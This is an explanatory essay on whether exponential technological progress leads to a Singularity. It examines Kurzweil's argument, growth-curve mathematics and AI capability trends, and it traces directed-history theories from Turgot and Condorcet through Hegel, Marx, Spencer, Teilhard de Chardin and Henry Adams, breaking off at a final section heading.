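# Does exponential technological progress lead to a Singularity? Kurzweil's argument and earlier theories of history with a direction

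## What the Singularity claim says, and the growth curves it depends on

The technological Singularity is a predicted period of technological change so fast that it breaks with all earlier human history. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects it around 2045. The term predates his forecast. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers recounts in *The Singularity* (2010) that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the term in 1983 and that Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* helped to spread it in 2005.

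Kurzweil supports his date for the Singularity by arguing that progress has been speeding up since life began, for a reason that still operates. Philosophers from Condorcet in the eighteenth century onwards made similar claims that history as a whole moves in one direction. Whether Kurzweil's argument works depends partly on history and partly on fairly simple mathematics. The mathematics matters because people use "accelerating" and "exponential" for curves that lead to very different futures.

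### The argument in four steps

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity*, a talk published on the website Edge, gets from the distant past to the middle of this century in a few paragraphs. With the steps numbered, the argument runs like this:

1. Technological progress has accelerated throughout history.
2. The acceleration has a lasting cause: people use each generation of technology to build the next. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns.
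3. The acceleration will continue, because whenever one technical method nears its limits another takes over.
4. Within decades, therefore, change will become so rapid that it looks like "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

Chalmers recommends numbering premises because it shows what an opponent has to deny and what else denying it would commit them to. Here, a historian might grant that progress has accelerated but attribute the acceleration to causes that will not recur. An economist might accept that tools help to build better tools but doubt that the acceleration will last, since each new idea may take more work to find than the one before. It is also possible to accept premises 1 to 3 and still reject the conclusion, because acceleration alone does not determine a date or what would count as a rupture.

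### Four meanings of "singularity"

Part of the trouble is that "singularity" has several meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) found nine in use, often several in the same text. Four matter most for Kurzweil's argument.

The mathematical meaning is a finite-time singularity, a definite date at which a curve goes to infinity. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought this plausible as a literal forecast. Vinge meant a horizon beyond which prediction fails, because people cannot foresee what minds much cleverer than their own will do. Good's intelligence explosion is runaway self-improvement in machines, and Chalmers uses the word "singularity" for that process whether or not anything becomes infinite. The last meaning is change that is very fast but finite. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025)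 uses the phrase "a century in a decade" for progress at ten times the old speed. Kurzweil's rupture is also very fast but finite. According to the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011), an appendix to his 2005 book derives formulas that allow growth to infinity, but he dismissed them because matter and energy appear to be finite.

An argument for one of these does not establish another. Chalmers, for example, argues for an intelligence explosion on the grounds that people will build human-level AI, that AI beyond the human level will follow soon after, and that AI far beyond it will follow soon after that. None of these premises concerns the speed of past technological change. Such an explosion could come after a century of slow progress, and progress could accelerate for centuries without producing a machine that designs its successor. Sandberg therefore warns that long-run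 data on the rate of change probably cannot be used to support or dispute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon.

Prediction can fail even when nothing is growing. Sandberg describes a market model in which supply and demand set a price step by step. Under some settings the price moves chaotically, and small measurement errors compound until forecasting becomes impossible. A curve that goes to infinity, by contrast, is perfectly predictable until it gets there.

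Some of the meanings conflict. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person assumes that the future will still be predictable once there are minds beyond ours, which contradicts the strong form of Vinge's view, and that those minds won't change the doubling time, which contradicts the strong form of Good's.

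### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Three curves come up throughout the debate, and they differ in how the percentage growth rate changes as the quantity grows. In exponential growth the rate stays constant, in hyperbolic growth it rises, and in logistic growth it falls towards zero.

One formula covers the exponential and the hyperbolic case. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, takes it from a 1960 paper on world population by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. If y is the quantity and s a positive constant, then

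growth rate = s · y^B, or equivalently dy/dt = s · y^(1+B).

When B = 0, the factor y^B equals 1 and the growth rate is s. The solution is an exponential with a constant doubling time, y = y₀ · e^(st), where y₀ is the starting value and t is time.

When B is greater than 0, the growth rate rises as y grows, and y reaches infinity at a finite date. This happens because y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows, falls by the same amount, sB, every year under the equation above. It therefore reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B) / (sB), when y becomes infinite. Some writers reserve the word "hyperbolic" for B = 1, but every positive B leads to a finite-time singularity, and a smaller B only delays it. With a starting value of 1 and initial growth of 2% a year, the singularity comes after 50 years if B = 1, after 100 years if B = 0.5 and after 500 years if B = 0.1. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for the world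 economy since 10,000 BCE is 0.55.

A positive B means that scale itself speeds up growth. If two islands of equal size each grow at 2% a year and have nothing to do with each other, their combined economy also grows at 2%, so exponential growth needs no interaction between the parts of a system. If the islanders then start copying each other's inventions and B = 1, the joined economy is twice the size of each island's and therefore grows twice as fast, at 4%. Anyone who claims that B is positive needs to explain how scale has this effect.

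Logistic growth needs a ceiling, L. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as

dy/dt = k · (1 − y/L) · y.

While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly an exponential with growth rate k. As y rises, the bracket shrinks. Absolute growth is fastest at y = L/2, the turning point, and then falls toward zero as y nears L.

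All three curves in the table start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10, and the hyperbolic curve has B = 1.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.67 |
| 40 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.48 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| 50 | 2.52 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 100 | 5.06 | 7.39 | – |
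| 200 | 9.04 | 54.60 | – |

After ten years, the highest and lowest figures differ by less than 3%, which is smaller than the likely error in most historical data. By year 49, the hyperbolic curve is almost twenty times as high as the exponential. The hyperbolic curve takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Chalmers uses the same arithmetic to describe what he calls a speed explosion. If AI designers double their own speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, they complete infinitely many doublings in four years. He adds that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point.

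A growth model can still be useful if it projects infinite output or knowledge, though nobody in this literature expects either to become infinite in reality. Sandberg compares such models with theories of gravity, whose equations also contain singularities. Physicists take these as a sign that the theory has reached the limit of where it applies. Roodman similarly takes a projected infinity as a sign that the economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Output might rise enormously, or the economy might collapse after using up something it depends on.

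A growth rate can keep rising without producing a singularity. Sandberg works through a borderline case in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the quantity. This produces a double exponential, which eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. If the growth rate rises with the square of the logarithm, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil preferred the double exponential. He thought it hard to justify a growth law for knowledge with an exponent above 1, which in Roodman's notation means a B above 0.

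### An exponential has no special date

An exponential curve has no "knee", or point where it suddenly turns upwards, although much popular writing about the Singularity refers to one. Moving forward by T years on an exponential only multiplies every value by the same number, e^(sT). Redrawing the exponential in the table from year 100, in units 7.39 times as large, gives exactly the picture that began at year 0. The position of the apparent bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis, and on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps up multiply the value by the same number, the curve is a straight line.

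An exponential accelerates in the sense that its yearly gains grow. In the example, the gain rises from about 0.02 at the start to 0.15 a century later, while the percentage rate stays the same. The evidence for premise 1 therefore has to show whether the yearly gain or the percentage rate is rising. Growing yearly gains fit all three curves, including a logistic curve before its turning point, so only a rising percentage rate is evidence for a hyperbola.

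The step from premise 3 to premise 4 therefore needs a further assumption. One way to get a date is to claim that growth is hyperbolic, which Kurzweil declined to do. The other is to use a threshold from outside the curve, such as the total computing capacity of human brains, which he expected machines to pass around 2030. This can be sensible, but if passing the threshold would change little, even a perfectly accurate exponential forecast gives no reason to expect a rupture.

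A chart's axes can hide the difference between the curves. Roodman (2020) explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that a hyperbolic series still bends upwards on a logarithmic vertical axis. It becomes a straight line only when the time axis is also logarithmic and counts backwards from the date of the singularity, which the person drawing the chart has to choose first.

### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

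The standard reply to any exponential forecast is that growth in the real world levels off. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, objects that the lily pads in one of his own illustrations may double their coverage of a pond every few days, but they cannot cover more than the whole pond. Such limits are hard to escape for physical resources. Sandberg calculates that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes.

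The reply is weaker than it sounds because it leaves out when growth will level off. In the example above, raising the logistic ceiling from 10 to 20 changes the value in year 20 from 1.477 to 1.485, and no historical series is accurate enough to detect that difference. Early data are useful for estimating the growth rate but contain almost no information about the ceiling or the turning point. Sandberg and colleagues also construct S-shaped curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. For these curves, even an infinite number of perfect measurements before that point would not determine the ceiling or the turning point.

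People who fit logistic curves tend to place the turning point close to the present. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters have kept announcing an imminent peak while production rose. A July 2020 paper estimated that Covid-19 infections worldwide would eventually total 14.12 million, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

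There is a similar dispute over AI. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long a human professional needs for the software tasks that the system completes on half of its attempts. In its 2025 study, METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the fifteen leading models in the data and put its turning point at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point, so their fit left room for only one more doubling after that date. They concede that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a logistic curve. METR kept adding models until May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who reanalysed the results in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,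 do not dispute that the rise is still exponential. This is evidence against a turning point in June 2025, but not for or against a later one, such as in 2028.

Nguyen and Fithian instead question how progress is measured. They estimate that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold step. More generally, the same history can look explosive or steady depending on the unit, because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. Unlike dollars or transistors, technological progress has no built-in unit, so whoever chooses one largely determines the shape of the curve.

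### What makes a theory one of directed history

A theory that history has a direction has four parts: the direction in which history as a whole is moving, the mechanism that drives it, the end state it leads to, and evidence from the past. In Kurzweil's theory, technology becomes more powerful at an ever faster pace, driven by the law of accelerating returns, and this leads to the Singularity. His evidence is computing trends and a dated list of major events in natural and human history.

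Neither Moore's law nor Good's intelligence explosion is a theory of history. Moore's law describes one product over several decades. Good's intelligence explosion has a mechanism and an outcome, but it depends on somebody building a machine more intelligent than any human, and it would be just as plausible if the previous thousand years had been stagnant.

A direction is also different from a purpose. *Machines of Loving Grace* accuses Kurzweil of teleology, or reading an aim into events that have none, and some older theories did openly assume such an aim. But a mechanism can push steadily one way without aiming at anything, as competition between firms tends to lower costs. Growth curves are least able to supply the end state. A hyperbola at least reaches infinity at a finite date, but an exponential can give a theory only a direction, so the end state has to come from somewhere else.

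## Theories that history has a direction, from Condorcet to Teilhard de Chardin (1750 to 1955)

Plato and Aristotle thought history moved in cycles, with natural disasters and political decay repeatedly undoing what people built. Augustine, the fifth-century bishop of Hippo, thought history moved in one direction, but toward heaven, and only for those God had chosen. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* traces to eighteenth-century Europe the idea that humanity as a whole improves on earth. By then Newton had explained the motion of falling bodies and planets with one law, and science had become the clearest example of people building on their predecessors' work.

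### Turgot: knowledge as an inheritance

In December 1750 Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, a 23-year-old student who later ran Louis XVI's finances, gave a lecture at the Sorbonne in Paris titled *On the Successive Advances of the Human Mind*. He began by contrasting nature with human history. Plants and animals, he said, only replace the dead with copies, but people have language and writing, so each generation can pass on what it knows along with its own discoveries.

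Turgot also thought this growth feeds itself. Once farmers can feed more people than the farms employ, some people have the leisure to study. Their discoveries help the rest of society, which in turn encourages more study. Better mathematics lets physicists frame more precise hypotheses, and their experiments give mathematicians new problems. "Progress leads to further progress", he said, but he gave no rate for it and called humanity's overall progress slow. He was astonished that people had stamped letters on medals for two thousand years before anyone thought of pressing them onto paper.

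The fall of Rome was an obvious difficulty for Turgot, who replied that the crafts survived because people needed them to live. While learning decayed, medieval artisans came up with clocks, spectacles, windmills and paper, and after the invention of printing scholars could draw on what the artisans had found out. He believed that even wars did some good by mixing peoples and spreading what they knew.

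Turgot conceded that the sciences had stalled in Egypt, India and China, where priests or rulers treated early discoveries as final. If whole civilisations can stall in this way, knowledge accumulates only where institutions let it, and his theory supports a tendency toward progress rather than a guarantee. The theory also describes progress toward "still higher perfection", with no end state.

### Condorcet's tenth stage

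The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and revolutionary politician, turned Turgot's outline into a forecast in *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*. According to MacTutor, he wrote the book while hiding from an arrest warrant. It appeared in 1795, the year after he died in a prison cell. The book divides history into ten stages, and the tenth is the future.

In *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, Condorcet first defends trying to predict the future. Scientists assume that the laws of nature are constant, and he sees no reason why human faculties should develop without laws. He holds that a forecast of human progress deserves only as much confidence as the observations behind it can support.

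Condorcet hoped that inequality between nations would disappear, that inequality within each nation would shrink, and that human beings themselves would improve. He expected poorer nations to advance faster than Europe had, because they could adopt Europe's results without repeating its mistakes. To reduce inequality within nations, he relied on schooling and on pension and insurance funds calculated from life expectancy. Progress toward these first two hopes can be rapid, but it slows once those behind have caught up. Only the third hope requires progress to continue without a known limit.

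Condorcet defended that hope against the objection that a human mind can hold only so much, so discovery should eventually stop when existing knowledge takes up all its powers. He answered that as facts multiply, scientists group them under more general ones, improve their instruments, and simplify their methods and notation, so the same mind can take in more with the same effort. A student leaving school in his day could know more mathematics than Newton had learned or discovered. Condorcet expected two further inventions to help: tables that show at a glance how large numbers of facts are connected, and a universal language of symbols that people in any country could read, as they already read algebra.

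Condorcet also wanted more people to do science. He estimated that barely one in fifty of those born with talent received the education they needed. Universal schooling could therefore multiply the number of scientists by up to fifty, but only once, because after that no neglected talent would be left.

His more lasting mechanism is a loop in which science improves teaching and better teaching speeds up science, and the effect of each on the other is "incessantly increased". Condorcet was therefore claiming that progress accelerates, as well as that it has a direction. But a loop can speed something up without making it grow for ever. If each discovery improves teaching just enough to produce half a discovery more, which produces a quarter more, and so on, the total never exceeds two. If each discovery led to at least one further discovery, the total would have no limit. Condorcet did not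 say how strong the effect was, and he had no data from which to estimate it.

He then extended the argument to the body. Better medicine, food and housing would lengthen life until people died only from accidents or slow decay. They would not become immortal, but nobody could say how long that decay might take to set in. He also thought parents could probably pass on improvements in strength, and perhaps in intellect, because breeders had changed domestic animals and education might alter the physical basis of thought. Biologists have since rejected the idea that children inherit the effects of their parents' education.

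Condorcet then defines "indefinite" in the most mathematical passage of the chapter. A lifespan that keeps increasing may approach a limit that it never passes, or it may eventually exceed any given number of years. He calls both cases indefinite because people who do not know the limit cannot tell which case they are in.

A worked example shows how little the word then promises. Let average lifespan start at 40 years. In the first case, each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 100, so that after n generations the lifespan is

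100 − 60 · 0.9ⁿ.

In the second case, the first generation gains one year, the next half a year, the next a third, and so on:

40 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

The first series can never pass 100, while the second has no limit because the sum of these fractions eventually exceeds any number. Yet after ten generations, the lifespan is 79 years in the first series and 43 in the second, which takes more than 12,000 generations to reach 50. Improvement can therefore continue without limit even if it is slow and does not accelerate.

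Condorcet said that this uncertainty applied to human improvement in general. English readers could easily miss this, because "perfectibility" now suggests absolute perfection more strongly than it did in eighteenth-century French. For that reason, Keith Michael Baker often used "betterment" instead in his 2004 translation of the chapter from Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*.

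### Malthus's two objections

The English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus answered Condorcet in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), with one objection about food and another about logic.

Condorcet anticipated that if progress fed more people, population might grow until it outran the food supply, and humanity might then swing between plenty and misery. He thought this danger very remote, if it ever arose, because nobody could foresee how well people would learn to produce food. He also expected that by then people would have given up the religious prejudices that kept them from limiting births, and would care about their children's happiness rather than their number.

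Malthus complained that writers on human perfectibility always placed the problem of overpopulation at a "great and almost immeasurable distance". He held that population was already pressing on the food supply and always had been. Unchecked, he argued, population doubles every 25 years, while food production can at best rise by a fixed amount in the same time. If both start at 1, after a century population would be 16 and food 5. Any exponential eventually overtakes any straight line, so on these assumptions better farming only delays the shortage. He rejected Condorcet's remedy on moral grounds.

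Condorcet's view has held up better than Malthus's on this point. The world has about eight times as many people as in 1798, they live more than twice as long on average, and birth rates have fallen in most countries. Malthus was right that exponential growth overtakes linear growth, but food production did not grow linearly and population did not keep to his exponential curve.

His second objection has lasted better. He accused Condorcet of inferring unlimited progress from a partial improvement whose limit nobody could determine. But a limit can exist even if no one can locate it. Sheep breeders in Leicestershire, for instance, had produced animals with ever smaller heads and legs. Although no one knew where the process would end, they did not expect it to produce sheep with no heads or legs.

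This objection applies to Condorcet's claim that nature "has fixed no limits to our hopes", but not to his definition of "indefinite", which allows for an unknown limit. Nor does it settle the case of science, where he argued from the way people compress knowledge and was not just extending a trend. After Malthus, though, anyone who expected unlimited progress needed a reason to think that no limit existed, and could not rely on the limit being unknown.

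### Four nineteenth-century theories

The next theorists focused more on the pattern of history than on its speed. The table follows the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| | Direction | Mechanism | End state | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegel | Growing freedom | New ideas arise within old ones and clash with them | A state whose citizens recognise one another as free | Political history from ancient Asia to Protestant Europe |
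| Comte | From religious to scientific explanation | People look for explanations that help them predict and act | Scientific thinking in every field, including politics | The history of the sciences |
| Marx | Growing productive power | Technology outgrows the property system, and classes fight over it | Communism | The change from feudalism to capitalism |
| Spencer | From uniform to varied | Every cause has more than one effect | People fully adapted to living together | Astronomy, geology, biology and languages |

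The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel treated human history as part of the development of the world as a whole, which he understood as the development of *Geist*, or spirit. *Geist* is more than the sum of human minds, and it comes to know itself as free through human institutions. He divided history into four stages, each with more people free than the last: Asian despotism, Greece, Rome and the Germanic world after the Reformation. Rulers such as Napoleon advanced the process while pursuing their own ambitions. His account ends in his own time with constitutional monarchy, although the constitution he described resembled one that Prussian reformers drafted in 1819 and never put into force.

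The philosopher Eric Steinhart, in *Philosophy and the Singularity*, calls Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* perhaps the first "singularitarian" philosophy, because it describes an ascent to a final point of absolute knowledge. Hegel's book does have such an end point, but each stage follows from contradictions in the one before, which doesn't require the stages to get shorter.

Hegel regarded wars and disasters as necessary parts of the whole. The encyclopedia article *Progress, the Idea of* objects that if every possible change serves a rational purpose, "progress" no longer has a definite meaning. No event could count against the theory. Theodor Adorno, a German Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis, made the moral version of this objection in 1951 by refusing to treat the murder of millions of Jews as an interlude in a story of improvement.

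Auguste Comte, who gave sociology its name, had a theory that historians could check more easily. He held that every science passes through three stages. People first explain events by gods, then by abstract essences, and finally by laws that connect one observable event with another. The last stage, which he called positive, replaces the others because laws let people predict events and act on them. Scientists can keep discovering laws forever, but Comte expected no fourth stage. He did not claim that progress speeds up, and he applied the theory only to human thought.

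John Stuart Mill, Comte's most important British admirer, broke with him over his political conclusions. Comte wanted a few unelected officials to govern on the advice of a priesthood of social scientists. Mill agreed that ideas drive history but replied that they improve through open disagreement, which Comte's system would suppress. He thought progress could stop in Europe if institutions silenced original people. This is close to Turgot's point about stalled civilisations, and it makes the direction of history depend on political choices.

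Karl Marx kept Hegel's pattern of development through conflict but thought Hegel had reversed cause and effect. Marx argued that a society's technology and material resources determine its property rules in the long run, and that these rules shape the rest of society. As the productive forces grow, the old rules hold them back. In his account, merchants had overthrown feudal law for this reason, and he expected industrial workers to overthrow capitalist property next.

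Marx also noticed a change of pace. In the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, he and Friedrich Engels wrote that in barely a century the capitalist class had created greater productive forces than all earlier generations put together. This only requires the total to have more than doubled in a hundred years, which growth of about 0.7% a year would achieve. Every exponential adds as much in each doubling period as in all the time before. Marx's end state depends on a conflict over property and would follow from steady growth as well as from accelerating growth.

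### Whether Hegel and Marx thought the outcome inevitable

Specialists disagree about how much room these theories leave for choice. The current *Progress* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to both Hegel and Marx the view that progress is inevitable and that laws of history work independently of ordinary causes. It contrasts them with Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1784 of a hidden plan of nature. The entry favors the reading that Kant meant this plan as a working assumption, which people should act on because they would otherwise have no reason to hope or try.

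The reading is plausible for Hegel, since he explains the sequence of events by spirit's realisation of its own freedom. It fits Marx less well, because his mechanism consists of ordinary causes, such as machines, property laws and class interests. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia article also points out that he expected some revolutionaries to act on their understanding of historical trends. A person can be confident of an outcome because its causes are strong, without supposing that it would happen whatever people did.

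In 1877, Marx wrote a letter to a Russian journal, which he never sent, objecting to a critic who had turned his account of capitalism in Western Europe into a path that every nation must follow. He evidently did not want to claim a universal law of history, although he was much less guarded in his predictions about capitalism itself. Karl Popper later attacked the stronger claim that history follows such laws.

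### Spencer takes the theory beyond human history

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer claimed that progress follows a universal law. In an 1857 essay he defined progress as a change from uniform to varied structure, and he found this change in the solar system, the earth's crust, living things and languages. He explained every case by the same principle, that "every cause produces more than one effect".

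Taken literally, this leads to exponential growth. If every cause has two effects and each effect is also a cause, the number of effects doubles at each step, but the steps need not come any faster. The rule is also too easy to satisfy, because it covers changes nobody would call progress, such as a window shattering into more numerous and more varied parts.

Spencer needed a second argument to show that change brings improvement as well as variety. He defined evil as a poor fit between a creature and its conditions, claimed that all living things gradually adapt, and concluded that evil must disappear as selfish people adapt to life in society. He also ranked human races by their supposed complexity. The Stanford Encyclopedia article questions whether a theory that sets such limits on part of humanity is an account of human progress at all.

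The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that morality cannot be derived from evolution. Natural selection favours whatever survives, and Huxley thought people become more ethical by resisting it. Adaptation can produce a parasite as easily as a moral person, so evolution alone cannot supply a good end state.

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher and contemporary of Spencer, added acceleration to the idea of cosmic evolution. In Steinhart's account, Peirce held that the universe evolves from chaos towards pure mind, and does so ever faster because the tendency to form regular patterns reinforces itself. The American historian Henry Adams soon tried to calculate dates from an accelerating curve. Teilhard de Chardin, the last major theorist in this line before computers became common, also described an accelerating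 cosmic evolution but made no such calculation.

### Teilhard's argument for the Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, worked on the Peking Man fossils in China. He completed his main book in the late 1930s, but the Catholic Church forbade him to publish it, as Wiley (2017) recounts in *Theologies of Information*. The book, *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), appeared only after his death, though he had set out much of its argument in a journal article in January 1947.

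In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, Teilhard de Chardin starts from what he took to be a law of nature, that consciousness increases as matter becomes more complex. Atoms form molecules, molecules form cells, and some animals develop brains. Human beings have crossed a threshold, because they know that they know.

Teilhard thought that threshold changed the pattern of evolution. Earlier species had branched apart. Human groups also spread out and grew different, but people who can reflect can also communicate and combine. And because the Earth is a sphere, a growing population cannot keep moving apart. The result is what Teilhard called the noosphere, a layer of thought around the planet on top of the layer of life.

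Teilhard described three "organs" of this layer. The first was education, which passed knowledge on as heredity passes on traits, but stored far more than chromosomes could. This was Turgot's idea of inheritance in biological language. The second was machines, which formed a single worldwide system. Each new machine depended on all the others, so machines sped up and multiplied their own growth. The third was radio, television and computers, which he saw as the beginnings of a shared brain. In 1947 electronic computers handled hundreds of thousands of signals a second, and he expected them to transform research by increasing the "speed of thought".

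The parts then drive one another. Machines put people out of work, which alarmed economists, but Teilhard welcomed it as a release of energy. He thought these people should and would turn to research, which had been the hobby of a few isolated individuals and now employed hundreds of thousands in teams. Research produces new machines and gives people power over their own biology. He expected evolution to "rebound" through knowledge of the atom, hormones, cells and heredity, as a rocket gains speed when its next stage fires.

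So far, the theory gives a mechanism for acceleration that one could examine. Its prediction about unemployment was weak even then, since people who lose their jobs to machines may find other work, or none, and few become scientists. But the number of researchers did keep growing, and computers did change their work.

Teilhard used a different argument for the end state. He wrote that humanity is converging, and that convergence cannot go on indefinitely without reaching its natural limit: "Every cone has an apex." At that limit, human thought would have a single centre. He called this final state the Omega Point in *The Phenomenon of Man*, and in the article he acknowledged that it might be several million years away.

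Teilhard's image of a cone assumes that history converges to a point, which is what he needed to prove. Two curves can draw closer forever without meeting, just as lifespan in Condorcet's first case approaches 100 years without reaching it. Human beings could likewise become more and more united and still always remain somewhat divided. The speed of research does not fix the date of the end either, so Teilhard could describe rapid acceleration in 1947 and still put the end millions of years away.

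Teilhard then argued that once humanity was fully unified it would foresee its own extinction, and that people could not go on working if they believed that everything would be lost. He concluded that thought must escape from space and time towards a centre that preserves whatever is irreplaceable, and here he brought in God. Even if people do need this belief to keep working, it does not follow that such a centre exists.

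### Medawar's review and Teilhard's defenders

The harshest reply came from the British biologist Peter Medawar, who had recently won a Nobel Prize. In his review of *The Phenomenon of Man*, he called most of the book nonsense. In one of the sentences he ridiculed, Teilhard says that the best guarantee that a thing will happen is that it seems "vitally necessary" to us. The argument from extinction relies on the same step.

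Medawar complained mainly that Teilhard presented the book as a scientific treatise while using words such as "energy", "tension" and "dimension" as metaphors. Teilhard distinguished ordinary physical energy from a second, "radial" kind that grows with complexity and is somehow connected with consciousness. No physicist can measure radial energy, so calling it energy makes it sound more scientific than it is.

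Medawar also found no scientific support for Teilhard's claim that evolution has a main axis, which leads through ever larger brains to human beings. One can find a direction in any branching process by following the branch that leads to oneself. Teilhard set plants aside because they have no nervous system, and Medawar thought he was uneasy about insects.

Medawar's objection about measurement bears most directly on acceleration. Teilhard had written that complexity increases in geometrical progression, that is, exponentially, from single-celled animals upwards. Medawar replied that complexity is not the kind of quantity that can increase this way. He weakened the point by suggesting that Teilhard's radial energy might mean information content, which engineers can express as a number. But Teilhard had not measured information content, and a count of genetic information would not have measured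 consciousness. Without a unit of measurement, his "geometrical progression" meant only a large increase.

Other readers were kinder. In his introduction to the English edition, the biologist Julian Huxley, T. H. Huxley's grandson, praised Teilhard for basing bold speculation on a great mass of fact. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, in a 1960 review excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), found many luminous passages but thought the book too vague, because people with opposite views could read it with equal enthusiasm.

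Teilhard had died before any of this appeared. In the 1947 article he had already defended the theory as coherent and fruitful, and had said that anyone who doubted it should propose a better account of humanity as a whole. But coherence is weak support for a theory, since Hegel's and Spencer's systems were also coherent and led to different ends. Huxley accepted that human thought was converging, but in his introduction to *The Phenomenon of Man* he suggested that Teilhard would have done better to treat Omega as a new state of organisation than as a final one.

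## Two dated forecasts: Henry Adams in 1909 and the doomsday equation of 1960

Turgot, Condorcet and Teilhard all thought that progress produces further progress, but none of them calculated when it would reach an end. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams (1838–1918) estimated that human thought would reach its limit in 1921, or perhaps about 2025. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted two thousand years of population estimates with a curve that goes to infinity on 13 November 2026.

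### Adams's law of acceleration

Adams made his first attempt in 1904, in a chapter of his autobiography titled "A Law of Acceleration". He used coal to measure social progress because people in the nineteenth century already judged progress by coal output. By his rough estimate, the power that the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Part of the increase came from greater efficiency, since a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840.

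The name of the law is misleading, because a quantity that doubles every ten years grows at a constant 7% a year. Adams was describing an ordinary exponential, which has no special date, but he still chose one. He wrote that, at the rate of progress since 1800, every American who lived to the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Ten more doublings after 1900 would have made power about a thousand times greater, but not unlimited. World energy use grew only about tenfold in the twentieth century, and better engines fell far short of making up the difference.

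### The Rule of Phase

Five years later Adams tried a much steeper curve in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, an essay he dated 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it after Henry's death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The essay's title refers to the phase rule of the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, which states how freely temperature and pressure can vary while phases of a substance, such as ice, water and steam, coexist.

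Adams proposed treating human thought as a substance that also changes phase at critical points. He replaced pressure with "attraction", the pull of nature's forces on the mind, and temperature with acceleration, but kept volume. He offered no way to measure attraction.

Adams started from Comte's three stages to define his phases, accepting them in principle but drawing the boundaries elsewhere. He counted a new phase only when thought changed direction. He thought nobody disputed that this had happened between 1500 and 1700, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes turned from theology to mechanics, and the Church acknowledged the break by condemning Galileo in 1633. The move from many gods to one did not count, because people still looked to an unseen power that controlled their fate. Adams therefore had a single Religious Phase, from the beginnings of human thought to 1600, and then a Mechanical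 Phase, to about 1900. An Electric Phase and an Ethereal Phase would follow. The last was named after the ether, the invisible medium that physicists of the time thought carried light.

He then assumed that the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of the speed in the phase before, as in the series 6, 36, 1,296. For the length of the phases he turned the rule around, so that each lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before:

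- Religious Phase: 300² = 90,000 years, ending in 1600
- Mechanical Phase: 300 years, ending in 1900
- Electric Phase: √300, or about 17.5 years, ending in 1917
- Ethereal Phase: √17.5, or about 4 years, ending in 1921

Adams forecast that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He could imagine a long stationary period after that. But if people gained control of natural forces on a cosmic scale, he thought the result might be as surprising as water turning into vapour.

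A physicist might object that the Mechanical Phase was not over by 1900. Adams answered that another hundred years would hardly change the length of the last phase. If the Mechanical Phase lasted 400 years, the next phase would last 20 years, the square root of 400, and the Ethereal Phase about 4.5 years, the square root of 20, ending about 2025. Adams also suggested that the Mechanical Phase might have closed as early as 1870, around the time the dynamo came into use, but he did not work out the consequence. The next two phases would then last about 16 and 4 years, and thought would have reached its limit around 1890, about 20 years before he wrote the essay.

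### Why the borrowed physics gives no date

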